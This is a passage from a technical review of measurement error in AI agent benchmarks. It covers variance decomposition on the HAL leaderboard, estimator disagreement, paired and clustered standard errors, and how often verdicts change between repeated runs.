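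Comparisons also need *connectivity*, an unbroken chain of shared conditions. If models A and B have both run in scaffold X, and B and C have both run in scaffold Y, an analyst can compare A with C through B, provided that scaffolds help all models about equally. Without such a chain, the leaderboard splits into separate groups. Adding any constant to the effects of all the models in one group and subtracting it from the effects of their scaffolds would then leave every predicted score unchanged. If A and C were in different groups, the data therefore couldn't show which was better.

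Bayesian software still produces estimates when the data cannot separate two components, because every component has a prior. Suppose the data establish only that the scaffold and benchmark×scaffold variances add up to 1.0. The prior then determines how the 1.0 is divided between them, and 10,000 more runs of the same kind would not change the division. The results would still show an ordinary-looking estimate and interval for each component.

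Bulut found this problem in the public results for SWE-bench Verified, where 93 of 111 models appear in only one scaffold. For most runs, the assumed distributions of the effects determine the split between model and scaffold. As a check, he removed runs until every remaining model had at least two scaffolds and every remaining scaffold had at least two models. This left a "connected core" of 35 of the 166 runs, in which the scaffolds' share of the variance was less than half that in the full data.

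An incomplete table can still give good estimates if its models and scaffolds overlap. Bulut simulated 160 leaderboards, each with 15 models and 6 scaffolds, and kept only 30% or 60% of the possible model-scaffold pairs. When the true variances were 0.64 for scaffolds and 1.00 for model-scaffold pairings, the average estimates were 0.75 and 0.83. Including more pairs improved the results, while adding tasks helped little. The simulated leaderboards had far more overlap than the real one, so they support using the method where models and scaffolds cross, but not its split of the variance on the full leaderboard.

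When data are sparse, a single error can also distort the estimates. Two of the files Bulut downloaded were broken. One marked every task as failed for a Gemini 3 Pro run with a reported score of 69.6%. Keeping both files raised the variance of the model-scaffold pairings from 0.29 to 1.67, because the false zeros looked like a very poor match between model and scaffold.

HAL's weakest link is Browser-Use, the only scaffold that connects Online-Mind2Web to the other benchmarks, which it does through AssistantBench. Hardy and colleagues refitted their statistical model without AssistantBench and found that the estimates stayed stable. This is only mildly reassuring, because many of the evaluated models still connected Online-Mind2Web to the rest, and the estimates would also have stayed stable if the missing link had carried little information.

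### What HAL cannot separate

HAL would have 28,673 runs if every model–scaffold pair had attempted each of its benchmark's tasks once. It has 29,923, so few combinations of model, scaffold and task have a second run. The residual therefore combines run-to-run luck, any inconsistency in grading, and the task×model×scaffold interaction, which would arise if a model were unusually good at a particular task in a particular scaffold.

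Hardy and colleagues point out that their ranking coefficients don't require this separation, since all three sources can change the order of the models and count as error. They also tried adding a random effect for each combination of task, model and scaffold. The reliability estimates barely changed, which shows that the coefficients are robust to this addition. The test doesn't show where the variation comes from, because the added effect and the fixed logistic residual can account for the same variation.

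How to reduce the error depends on its source. Repeating each run would average out luck, but not a task×model×scaffold interaction, which would be the same in every repeat. Reducing error from inconsistent grading would take more grades rather than more runs. Some leaderboards collect repeated runs. Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, calls for five attempts per task.

### Five estimators on the same data

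Hardy and colleagues estimated the components in five ways. Two use linear mixed models, which treat the 0s and 1s as ordinary numbers, and two use logistic ones. Each type has a Bayesian version and a version based on maximum likelihood, which looks for the components that make the observed data most probable. The fifth is a distance-based method. For the pooled HAL data they give these shares of the total, with the remainder going to tasks, benchmarks and other interactions:

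| Estimator | Model | Scaffold | Model×scaffold | Task×model | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, maximum likelihood | 2.6% | 1.6% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 45.6% |
| Linear, Bayesian | 2.5% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 4.3% | 42.2% |
| Logistic, maximum likelihood | 3.3% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 23.6% |
| Logistic, Bayesian | 3.2% | 4.0% | 0.8% | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Distance-based | 1.5% | 1.4% | 3.5% | 24.0% | 30.2% |

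The linear models have the largest residuals because a pass-or-fail verdict is noisy even when the chance of a pass, *p*, is known exactly. The variance of this noise is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and about 0.05 when *p* is 95%. A linear model treats this variance as constant and includes all of it in the residual. Hardy and colleagues conclude that linear models understate how much of the variance comes from tasks, models and scaffolds.

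Part of this gap comes from a difference of scale rather than a mistake. The linear models describe variation in verdicts, while the logistic models describe variation in log-odds. Leaderboards report percentages, so a linear analysis is closer to what their readers see. Hardy and colleagues themselves use the Bayesian linear model to estimate Φ, the coefficient for score levels.

The choice of scale matters most for very hard benchmarks. Every model in the SciCode data scores below 10%. In log-odds, the gap between 2% and 6% is as large as the gap between 50% and 76%, so small percentage differences between models become large ones. Hardy and colleagues find that when many models score this low, reliability is higher on the log-odds scale than on the percentage scale.

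Fitting the logistic model by maximum likelihood has a different weakness. It often estimates a component as exactly zero when the data contain little information about it, much like a negative estimate that an analyst has reset to zero. In separate fits for the nine benchmarks, this method gives a task×model component of zero on five. On AssistantBench and USACO it also gives a model component of zero, which would mean that these benchmarks cannot rank models at all. The Bayesian averages are never zero, but this is partly because an average of positive values is always positive.

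Priors have the most influence on the scaffold component. On ScienceAgentBench, which has two scaffolds, scaffolds account for 4% of the variance in the linear model under maximum likelihood and 51% in the Bayesian version. The prior is a likely cause. Hardy and colleagues kept its scale at 2.5 for the linear model, although scores between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5. With only two scaffolds, the data provide little evidence against very large values. The logistic versions also disagree, at 5% and 26%.

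### The distance-based method

The estimates differ most for the task×model interaction. In the fits for individual benchmarks, the distance-based method attributes 40% to 57% of the variation to it. Hardy and colleagues report a range of 1% to 11% for the Bayesian logistic model, though the values in their full table range from 2% to 12%.

Rizzo and Székely (2010) developed the method in *DISCO analysis* to compare groups without assuming normal distributions. It measures the distance between every pair of observations and divides the total into between-group and within-group parts. Hardy and colleagues suggest that its figures may be high because it detects irregular patterns that the other models miss, or because it has no separate residual in the single-benchmark fits and so attributes unexplained variation to the interactions.

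Only the second explanation fits pass-or-fail data. Rizzo and Székely prove that their method is identical to ordinary analysis of variance when it uses squared distances. Two verdicts differ by either 0 or 1, and squaring changes neither number, so the distances add no information about irregular patterns.

Their formulas also show how much variation between groups to expect from noise alone, an amount that grows with the number of groups. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks and 13 models, which makes 3,900 task–model groups. With one run per task for each of its 23 model–scaffold pairs, there would be 6,900 runs, fewer than two per group. If every verdict were a coin toss, about 52% of the variation would still appear as task×model interaction. The reported figure is 45%, after Hardy and colleagues rescaled the shares to add up to 100%. They describe the distance-based figures as an upper bound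 on the interaction, but noise alone could produce a bound this high, so it isn't evidence that the interaction is large.

### What survives the choice of method

In all five methods' estimates, differences between models account for only 1.5% to 3.3% of the variation in the pooled data, and differences between tasks account for several times as much. This result does not depend on any single model. When Hardy and colleagues removed each of the 54 models in turn and refitted the logistic model by maximum likelihood, the model share stayed between 2.8% and 3.6%. When they removed one combination of benchmark and scaffold at a time, it ranged from 2.6% to 4.4%.

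The contrast between ranking systems and ranking models also remains, at least within the Bayesian logistic analysis, if we average the posterior draws of Eρ² instead of taking their medians. The ranges quoted earlier used medians; with averages, the coefficients run from 0.91 to 0.99 for systems and from 0.20 to 0.82 for models. The figures for individual benchmarks are less stable. For ranking models, SciCode has a median of 0.81 and an average of 0.74, while AssistantBench has a median of 0.18 and an average of 0.26.

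The estimated size of the task×model interaction changes with the estimation method, and so does the estimated size of the scaffold component on a single benchmark. On USACO, estimates of the model×scaffold interaction range from 0% to 10%, which is expected because only one model has run in both scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues advise treating such disagreement between methods as a sign that the benchmark lacks the data to answer the question, rather than choosing the most convenient method.

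Uncertainty about scaffold main effects affects rankings less than score levels, because these effects enter Φ but not Eρ². Any claim that a model exceeds a fixed threshold therefore depends on one of the components that HAL measures least precisely.

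## Variance from tasks and benchmarks

"Task variance" can mean three things. Some tasks are harder than others for every model. Some tasks suit particular models, so a generally weaker model passes where a stronger one fails. And a whole benchmark can suit particular models, for example if one model is unusually good at operating websites.

Differences in difficulty cancel when all the models attempt the same tasks, so they change absolute scores but not rankings. The task×model and benchmark×model interactions can change both. Adding tasks from the same benchmark averages out the task×model interaction but does not reduce the benchmark×model interaction, because the added tasks share the features of the benchmark that suit a particular model.

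### The sizes of the components in HAL

Hardy and colleagues estimate all of these effects in their pooled analysis of HAL. The standard deviations below are in log-odds and come from their Bayesian logistic model. The last two columns give shares of the total variance in both logistic fits.

| Source | Standard deviation | 95% interval | Share, Bayesian | Share, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
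| Task | 2.41 | 2.25 to 2.58 | 30% | 33% |
| Benchmark | 2.45 | 1.39 to 4.21 | 30% | 26% |
| Residual | 1.81 | fixed | 17% | 24% |
| Task×model | 0.88 | 0.75 to 1.01 | 4% | 0.4% |
| Model | 0.78 | 0.52 to 1.07 | 3% | 3% |
| Benchmark×model | 0.52 | 0.12 to 0.80 | 1.5% | 2% |
| All terms that involve scaffolds | – | – | 15% | 12% |

Differences in difficulty between tasks and between benchmarks account for about 60% of the variance in each fit. An average model has a 12% chance of passing an average task, a 61% chance of passing a task one standard deviation easier, and about a 1% chance of passing a task one standard deviation harder.

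SWE-bench Verified has a similar spread. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 173 systems on the benchmark's 500 tasks and estimated a standard deviation of 2.65. The estimate excludes 28 tasks on which every system had the same result, since these affect the level of the scores but not the differences between systems.

The interactions are much smaller than the differences in difficulty, but about as large as the differences between models. Suppose model A is one standard deviation better than model B overall. If the effects are normally distributed, as the analysis assumes, B is still more likely than A to succeed on about 27% of the tasks in a benchmark that favours neither model. B would also be the better model on about one benchmark in seven.

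### Why a 3% share can still support a ranking

Models are easier to tell apart on HAL than a model share of 3% seems to suggest. The 3% is the model's share of the variance in a single verdict, and a leaderboard score averages many verdicts. Task and benchmark difficulty, which account for about 60% of the variance, also cancel when models are compared.

Leaving scaffolds aside, for a benchmark of 100 tasks with one run per task, the model variance is 0.61 and the benchmark×model variance is 0.27, in squared log-odds. The task×model variance and the residual add up to 4.06, but averaging over 100 tasks reduces their sum to 0.04.

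For a claim about this benchmark only, the benchmark×model variance counts as signal:

Eρ² = (0.61 + 0.27) ÷ (0.61 + 0.27 + 0.04) = 0.96

For a claim about agent tasks in general, it counts as error:

Eρ² = 0.61 ÷ (0.61 + 0.27 + 0.04) = 0.66

With a 3% share, a ranking can be almost perfectly repeatable on one benchmark but still be a mediocre ranking of general ability. Differences between scaffolds make the ranking less reliable in both respects.

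In the separate fits for each benchmark, the share of variance due to models is also a poor guide to how reliably the benchmark ranks them. In the Bayesian logistic fits, models account for 14% of the variance on SWE-bench Verified Mini and 6% on SciCode, but Eρ² for ranking models is higher on SciCode (0.81 versus 0.54). Task difficulty makes up 72% of the variance on SciCode but cancels out when models are compared, and the model×scaffold interaction is only 1.5%. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, that interaction is 13%, nearly as large as the model component.

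The share also depends on which models are in the data. Hardy and colleagues point out that current frontier models are often similar, so a benchmark that reliably ranked an older, more varied group may fail to separate today's models. If the models in HAL were twice as spread out and nothing else changed, their share of the variance would rise from 3% to about 11%. The same change would raise Eρ² for general ability in the example above from 0.66 to 0.89.

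### How far the benchmarks disagree

If the benchmark×model interaction matters, different benchmarks should rank the same models differently. Hardy and colleagues report Kendall's tau for every pair of HAL benchmarks. This coefficient is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Here are some of the 36 values, with the share of model pairs in the same order if there are no ties:

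| Benchmarks | Kendall's tau | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench and SWE-bench Verified Mini | −0.40 | 30% |
| AssistantBench and Online-Mind2Web | −0.06 | 47% |
| USACO and SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.03 | 52% |
| AssistantBench and GAIA | 0.49 | 74% |
| ScienceAgentBench and τ-bench Airline | 0.59 | 79% |

The average over all 36 pairs of benchmarks is 0.22, which means that two benchmarks agree, on average, on the order of about 61% of model pairs. Benchmarks on similar subjects can rank models differently. USACO and SWE-bench Verified Mini both test programming, and AssistantBench and Online-Mind2Web both test work on the web, but neither pair agrees more than expected by chance. The two benchmarks that agree most closely test different subjects, scientific data analysis and airline customer service.

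The value of −0.40 is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The two benchmarks have at most 18 models in common, and two unrelated rankings of 18 models would typically give a tau about 0.17 away from zero. It is also the lowest of 36 values, so chance probably made it lower. It does show that AssistantBench results can't replace results on fixing code, but it doesn't show that skill at one task harms the other.

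The benchmarks also use different scaffolds. If the benchmark×model interaction were the only cause of disagreement, tau would typically be about 0.49, based on HAL's variance components. The actual average is less than half of that, so scaffolds and chance must account for much of the disagreement.

In the pooled analysis, the ranking of models on CORE-Bench Hard agrees most closely with the overall ranking, with a tau of 0.84, compared with 0.34 for USACO and 0.26 for AssistantBench. This agreement is partly circular, because CORE-Bench Hard contributes more model–scaffold pairs to the overall ranking than any other benchmark.

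### Comparing two models task by task

Since task difficulty cancels, the error bar on the gap between two models should exclude it. The usual calculation includes it by taking the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, as if the models had attempted different tasks.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advised evaluators to compare two models using paired differences, which means subtracting one model's score from the other's on each task and calculating the standard error of those differences.

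Suppose model A passes 60 of 100 tasks and model B passes 50. Both pass 45 of the tasks, A alone passes 15, B alone passes 5, and both fail 35. The separate standard errors are 4.9 and 5.0 points, which combine to 7.0. The 95% interval for A's 10-point lead is then −4 to 24 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

The paired differences are 1 on 15 tasks, −1 on 5 and 0 on 80. Their variance is 0.19, which gives a standard error of 4.4 points and an interval of about 1 to 19 points. The interval now excludes zero, with no new runs of either model. The estimate is more precise because the models agree on 80 tasks.

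If the two models' scores have the same variance, pairing reduces the variance of the gap by a fraction equal to the correlation between the scores. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves it. (Miller's own worked example gives a reduction of one third at this correlation, but the formula beside it gives one half.)

Correlations of about this size seem to be common. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of the gap between two models' scores is usually close to the standard error of one model's score, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, the gap between a typical pair of models must be about 11 points to be statistically significant without pairing and about 8 points with it.

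When a leaderboard publishes only one error bar per model, Wang's result lets readers use that error bar as a rough estimate of the error in the gap between two models.

Pairing can change a study's conclusions. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) compares versions of a coding agent on the same 93 to 100 tasks, and several of its main results on SWE-bench are significant only in the paired analysis. However, pairing does not remove the task×model interaction. If A passed 15 more tasks because the set happened to suit it, those passes still count toward the gap, and the paired standard error estimates how much the gap might change with a new set of tasks.

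### Tasks that share a repository or a template

The calculations so far assume that tasks are independent draws. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from the code repositories of 12 software projects. A model that knows one project well may do better on all of that project's tasks, so 500 such tasks carry less information than 500 unrelated ones.

Miller recommends *clustered standard errors* for this situation, a technique from the social sciences that treats each group of questions, rather than each question, as independent. On the reading test DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error of an Anthropic model's score from 0.44 to 1.34. It nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which translates the same 250 maths questions into several languages, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

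Clustered standard errors also work for paired differences. Suppose the 100 tasks in the earlier example come from ten repositories with ten tasks each, and A's net lead in them is 5, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, −2 and −3 tasks. The average lead is one task per repository. Subtracting 1 from each lead, squaring the results and adding them gives 54. The square root is 7.3, and dividing by 100 tasks gives a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Clustering therefore widens the interval for A's 10-point lead back to −4 to 24, the same as without pairing.

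With so few repositories, even a large effect can be hard to establish. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compares two set-ups of one model, Qwen3.6, and repeats its tests with repositories as the unit. On SWE-bench Verified, one set-up's solve rate was 17.2 percentage points higher (interval 9.6 to 20.1). It was ahead in six repositories, level in five and behind in none. By chance, one set-up or the other would win all six about 3% of the time, and correcting for the number of tests raised this to 6%. On SWE-bench Pro, the gain was smaller, at 13.0 points, but it appeared in all 11 repositories and was clearly significant.

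Xu and colleagues found that clustering made little difference to their analysis of SWE-bench Verified. The top score usually overstates the leading system's ability, because the system in first place has usually also been lucky. They estimated this overstatement at 1.12 points when they resampled tasks individually and 1.16 when they kept tasks from the same repository together. This is reassuring about comparisons between systems but not about absolute scores, because an unusually hard repository lowers every system's score and so has little effect on which one ranks first.

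Safety tests often have the same problem because their authors generate many prompts from a few templates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies a standard approximation, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (prompts per template − 1) × correlation within a template

With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1 within templates, the design effect is 3.4. A test with 500 prompts from 20 templates is therefore about as precise as one with 147 independent prompts. If the model fails 10% of the prompts, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points instead of 1.3.

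Whether to cluster depends on the population the results are meant to generalize to. A company that cares only about the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified can treat the repositories as fixed and needs no correction for having sampled so few, but anyone who wants to generalize to other Python projects has a sample of only 12. HAL's variance components have no term for repositories or templates, so they cannot show how much of the task variance comes from either.

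### A wider range of models

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, applies generalizability theory to a very different population, more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. This public leaderboard ranks open models on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths and instruction following. The models range widely in size, and many are modified versions of others.

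The analysis describes each model by its architecture, its contributor (roughly, who submitted it) and its deployment type, such as whether its developers tuned it for chat, but has no term for the individual model. Benchmarks account for 43% of the variance, contributors for 9%, architecture for 4% and deployment type for 2%. A residual accounts for 15%, and interactions make up the rest. The terms that do not involve the benchmark add up to 27%, the closest equivalent to HAL's model share of 3%.

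The choice of models alone does not explain most of the gap between HAL's 3% model share and the 27% in *AI Cartography*. Each observation in *AI Cartography* is a model's average score on a whole benchmark, which removes most of the variance from single questions. Removing the task terms and the residual from HAL's components in the same way raises its model share to about 7%. The remaining gap is what one would expect from a more varied set of models, but HAL's benchmarks also differ more in difficulty, and its shares are calculated from log-odds rather than percentages.

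Model size explains why the wider population is easier to rank. About 40% of the variance in scores is linked to size, and a single general ability that rises with size explains much of what the six benchmarks have in common. But models also tend to pass or fail groups of questions together in ways that neither this ability nor the benchmark labels explain. Clustering by visible groups, such as repositories, may therefore miss some of the dependence between tasks.

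The top of the Open LLM Leaderboard looks more like HAL. The researchers re-ranked the models by estimated general ability, adjusting for contributor and deployment type, and the new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the published one. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% remained in the top 1%. The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily correct, but the comparison shows that a leaderboard can separate strong models from weak ones and still leave the order of the strongest in doubt.

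## Variance from repeated runs and random seeds

HAL has too few repeated runs to show how much a system's score varies between runs of the same setup. Other researchers have repeated their evaluations 5, 10 or 64 times. The share of verdicts that changed between runs ranged from almost none on some benchmarks to about a quarter on others.

### Why the same system gets different results

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running the model normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so two runs should in theory be identical.

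In practice, repeated runs can differ even at temperature zero. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result. A provider's server processes requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding can decide between them. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list several such causes in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* and note that reasoning models don't let users set the temperature.

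The agent's environment also varies between runs. *WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) had coding agents build websites at temperature 0 and looked for the causes of differences between runs. Sometimes a web server started too slowly, so the agent got an error in one run but not in another. Some commands hit a 60-second time limit in only one run, and directory listings returned files in a different order. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) restores its business applications to the same initial state before every run, which removes data left over from earlier runs but can't prevent differences in timing. Simulated users, such as the customers in τ-bench, also write different messages from run to run.

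Such small differences can compound from step to step. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, describe two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on a task from Django, a Python web framework. The first 93 tokens of the model's reasoning were the same. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

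Repeated runs nearly always diverge early. With the model DeepSWE-preview in a simple scaffold, half of the pairs of runs had diverged by token 5 at temperature 1, and by token 56 at temperature 0. Despite diverging early, runs of the same task still end with the same verdict for most tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more because differences have more steps to grow, but they did not test this.

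Researchers often describe repeated runs as "different seeds". A seed is the starting number of a random-number generator, and reusing it reproduces the same random draws. It has no effect on slow web pages, timeouts or rounding differences caused by server load. "Run" is therefore the better unit, since it covers everything that changes between attempts, including what the evaluator can't control.

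### The variance of a benchmark score

If a system passes a task with probability *p*, the pass/fail result of a single run has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *k* runs divides this *within-task variance* by *k*, and averaging over *n* tasks divides it again by *n*.

The probability *p* also differs from task to task. If the tasks are a sample from a larger set, this *between-task variance* is a second source of error, and only more tasks can reduce it. Adding the two gives:

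variance of the score = between-task variance ÷ *n* + average within-task variance ÷ (*n* × *k*)

Suppose a system never solves 40 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, solves 20 half the time and always solves the other 40. Its average pass rate is 50%. The 80 tasks it always or never solves have pass rates 0.5 away from this average, so the between-task variance is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. Only the other 20 tasks have within-task variance, so the average within-task variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. With one run per task, the variance of the score is (0.20 + 0.05) ÷ 100 = 0.0025, which gives a standard error of 5.0 percentage points. Five runs per task reduce the within-task term to 0.01, so the variance is (0.20 + 0.01) ÷ 100 = 0.0021 and the standard error is 4.6 points.

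If the claim is only about these 100 tasks, the between-task term drops out and the standard errors are much smaller:

| Claim about | One run per task | Five runs per task | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks of this kind | 5.0 points | 4.6 points | 4.5 points |
| The same 100 tasks | 2.2 points | 1.0 point | 0 |

A developer checking whether an update has broken something on a fixed internal test needs the 1.0, but someone estimating how the system would do on other tasks needs the 4.6, which extra runs barely improve.

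*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula above and a second one that treats every run as if it were a separate task. For 100 tasks with five runs each, the second formula gives 2.2 points, which is too small for a claim about new tasks and too large for a claim about the same tasks.

Repeated runs can do little to reduce uncertainty when a benchmark has few questions. In one experiment, GPT-5 attempted each of the 26 questions in the hardest level of GAIA 64 times. It answered 44% correctly on average, but the 95% interval still ran from 28% to 60% because there were so few questions.

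Some recent benchmarks calculate the error for a fixed set of tasks. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), which tests engineering design, reports a 95% interval of 0.305 to 0.326 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 after three runs on the same 26 tasks. A separate analysis resamples both tasks and runs. *RecurSciBench* (2026), which tests whether research agents can improve themselves, bases its standard errors only on run-to-run variation. The agent EvoScientist scored 0.5053 at first and 0.5090 after a round of changes to itself, with standard errors of 0.0058 and 0.0035. The gain of 0.0037 is about half its standard error of 0.0068, so it could easily be due to chance even on these tasks.

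### Ten runs of SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified by running all 500 tasks ten times in each of 12 configurations. The configurations combined three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures (the model's recommended temperature and 0). DeepSWE-preview is a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from the French company Mistral. Nano-agent is a minimal scaffold that the researchers wrote, and R2E-Gym is the scaffold in which DeepSWE-preview was trained. The table shows the average score and the standard deviation between runs, both in percentage points.

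| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. This range depends on the number of runs (for ten, it is typically about three standard deviations), so the standard deviation is better for comparisons with other studies.

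All ten runs used the same tasks, so only the within-task term of the formula applies. A typical standard deviation of 1.5 points implies a within-task variance of 0.015² × 500 = 0.11. The variance would be this large if the system had a 50% chance of solving each of 45% of the tasks and a certain outcome on the rest. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the total variance of a single verdict is 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.23, so about half of it comes from variation between runs on the same task.

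These estimates are rough. After ten runs, a measured standard deviation of 1.5 points is compatible with a true value from 1.0 to 2.7. The highest figure in the table, 1.8 points for Qwen3-32B, implies a within-task variance of 0.16. The maximum at a 22% pass rate is 0.17, which would require every task to be equally hard. Either the ten runs were unusually spread out by chance, or something such as a server problem affected many tasks in the same run. In the second case, the formula would understate the error, because it assumes that luck on one task is independent of luck on another.

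At temperature 0, the standard deviations ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points and exceeded 1.5 in three of the six configurations. Bjarnason and colleagues report that temperature 0 never reduced the variance and sometimes increased it. Ten runs are too few to establish an increase, since even the change from 0.7 to 1.2 points could be due to chance, but they are enough to show that temperature 0 doesn't make results repeatable. It can also change what the evaluation measures. DeepSWE-preview's score in nano-agent fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature 0, so an evaluator who chose that setting for stability would have measured a much weaker system.

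If two systems each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the gap between their single-run scores has a standard error of 2.1 points. A new method that scores two or three points higher in one run may therefore be no better. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point improvement at the 5% significance level requires nine runs of each system, and a one-point improvement requires 36. These run counts apply only to these 500 tasks, and whether to spend the money on more tasks instead has to be decided when designing the whole evaluation.

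### How many verdicts change

Two runs on a task with pass probability *p* disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The expected share of tasks whose verdict changes between two runs is therefore twice the average within-task variance. For an average within-task variance of 0.11, that share is 22%.

In the website study, Yang and colleagues counted such changes. The first-attempt result differed between two runs on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) with the model MiniMax M2.7 and on 104 of 820 (12.7%) with GLM-5. This implies a within-task variance of about 0.06, but the scores are less stable than that suggests, because the benchmark groups tasks into projects of 20 that build on each other, and an agent that fails a task twice has to skip the rest of the project. GLM-5 passed 60% of one project's tasks in one run and 25% in another. Yang and colleagues conclude that luck alone can move the overall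 pass rate after two attempts by about 6 points.

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) found even more variation on a benchmark of 16 Java programming scenarios, each with two versions, one with a relaxed simulated user and one with an irritable one. In five runs on each of the 32 versions, GLM-5.1 passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. These unstable cases are half the benchmark, although the paper describes the variation as concentrated in a small set of them.

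The headline score looks much steadier than the pass rate, with a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100. It averages the pass rate with five ratings by a language model, so a change in the pass rate moves the score by only a sixth as much. The published counts imply a within-task variance of 0.13, which gives the pass rate from a single run a standard error of 6.3 points.

Some systems' results hardly vary between runs. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed test for agents that operate a computer, includes five runs of the model Astra at low reasoning effort. Astra got full credit on 42 of the 50 tasks in all five runs, on two tasks in four runs, and on six tasks in none.

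A ranking can be fairly stable even when individual results are not. On *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents make software run faster, an agent's result on a single task typically varied by 7 to 13 points between runs, while its overall score varied by 0.6 to 3.9. Over three rounds, the top two and the last of the eight models kept their places, and only models with similar scores swapped places. Kendall's tau between the rounds' rankings was 0.79 to 0.86.

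### Intraclass correlation and consistency scores

Mustahsan and colleagues propose that evaluators report the *intraclass correlation* next to the average score:

intraclass correlation = between-task variance ÷ (between-task variance + within-task variance)

The intraclass correlation is close to 1 if a system nearly always gets the same result on a given task and tasks differ in difficulty. It is close to 0 if the choice of task doesn't help predict the result. On the hardest GAIA questions, it was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5, both with web search. Mustahsan and colleagues interpret this as evidence that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more capable.

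GPT-4o's within-task variance was about 0.04 and GPT-5's about 0.09, so GPT-5's verdicts changed roughly twice as often. GPT-4o still has the lower correlation because it got only 7% of the answers right, so its scores differed little between tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues use a different measure, outcome consistency, which is the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², or 1 minus four times the within-task variance. It is 1 if every task always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if every task succeeds half the time, although with only five runs such tasks score 0.2 on average. By this measure, GPT-4o would score 0.83 on the hardest GAIA questions and GPT-5 would score 0.62, the reverse of their order by intraclass correlation.

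Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task on GAIA and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks left after excluding 24 with known errors. Consistency was low for all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more. Another likely reason is that a model that always fails a task counts as perfectly consistent on it, as GPT-4o's consistency score of 0.83 shows.

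Reporting the within-task variance itself avoids both problems, since it doesn't depend on how different the tasks are and nobody will mistake it for a measure of quality. These values come from the studies above, with some calculated from their published counts or correlations:

| System | Benchmark | Pass rate | Within-task variance | Verdicts that change between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
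| Astra | *cua-speedrun* | 87% | 0.01 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | GAIA, hardest level | 7% | 0.04 | 9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Web-Bench (websites) | 17% | 0.06 | 12% |
| GPT-5 | GAIA, hardest level | 44% | 0.09 | 19% |
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | SWE-bench Verified | 34% | 0.11 | 22% |
| GLM-5.1 | AgentLens | 73% | 0.13 | 26% |

The GAIA figures also include any inconsistency in the language model that graded the answers.

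Mustahsan and colleagues advise trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation also improves. Their own results on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents, show why this is too strict. With web search, GPT-5 scored 77% and GPT-4o scored 64%, but GPT-5 had the lower intraclass correlation (0.50, against 0.74 for GPT-4o). With 64 runs on each of 50 questions, variation between runs contributes only about half a percentage point to the standard error of GPT-5's score, so the main uncertainty about its lead is whether it would hold on other questions.

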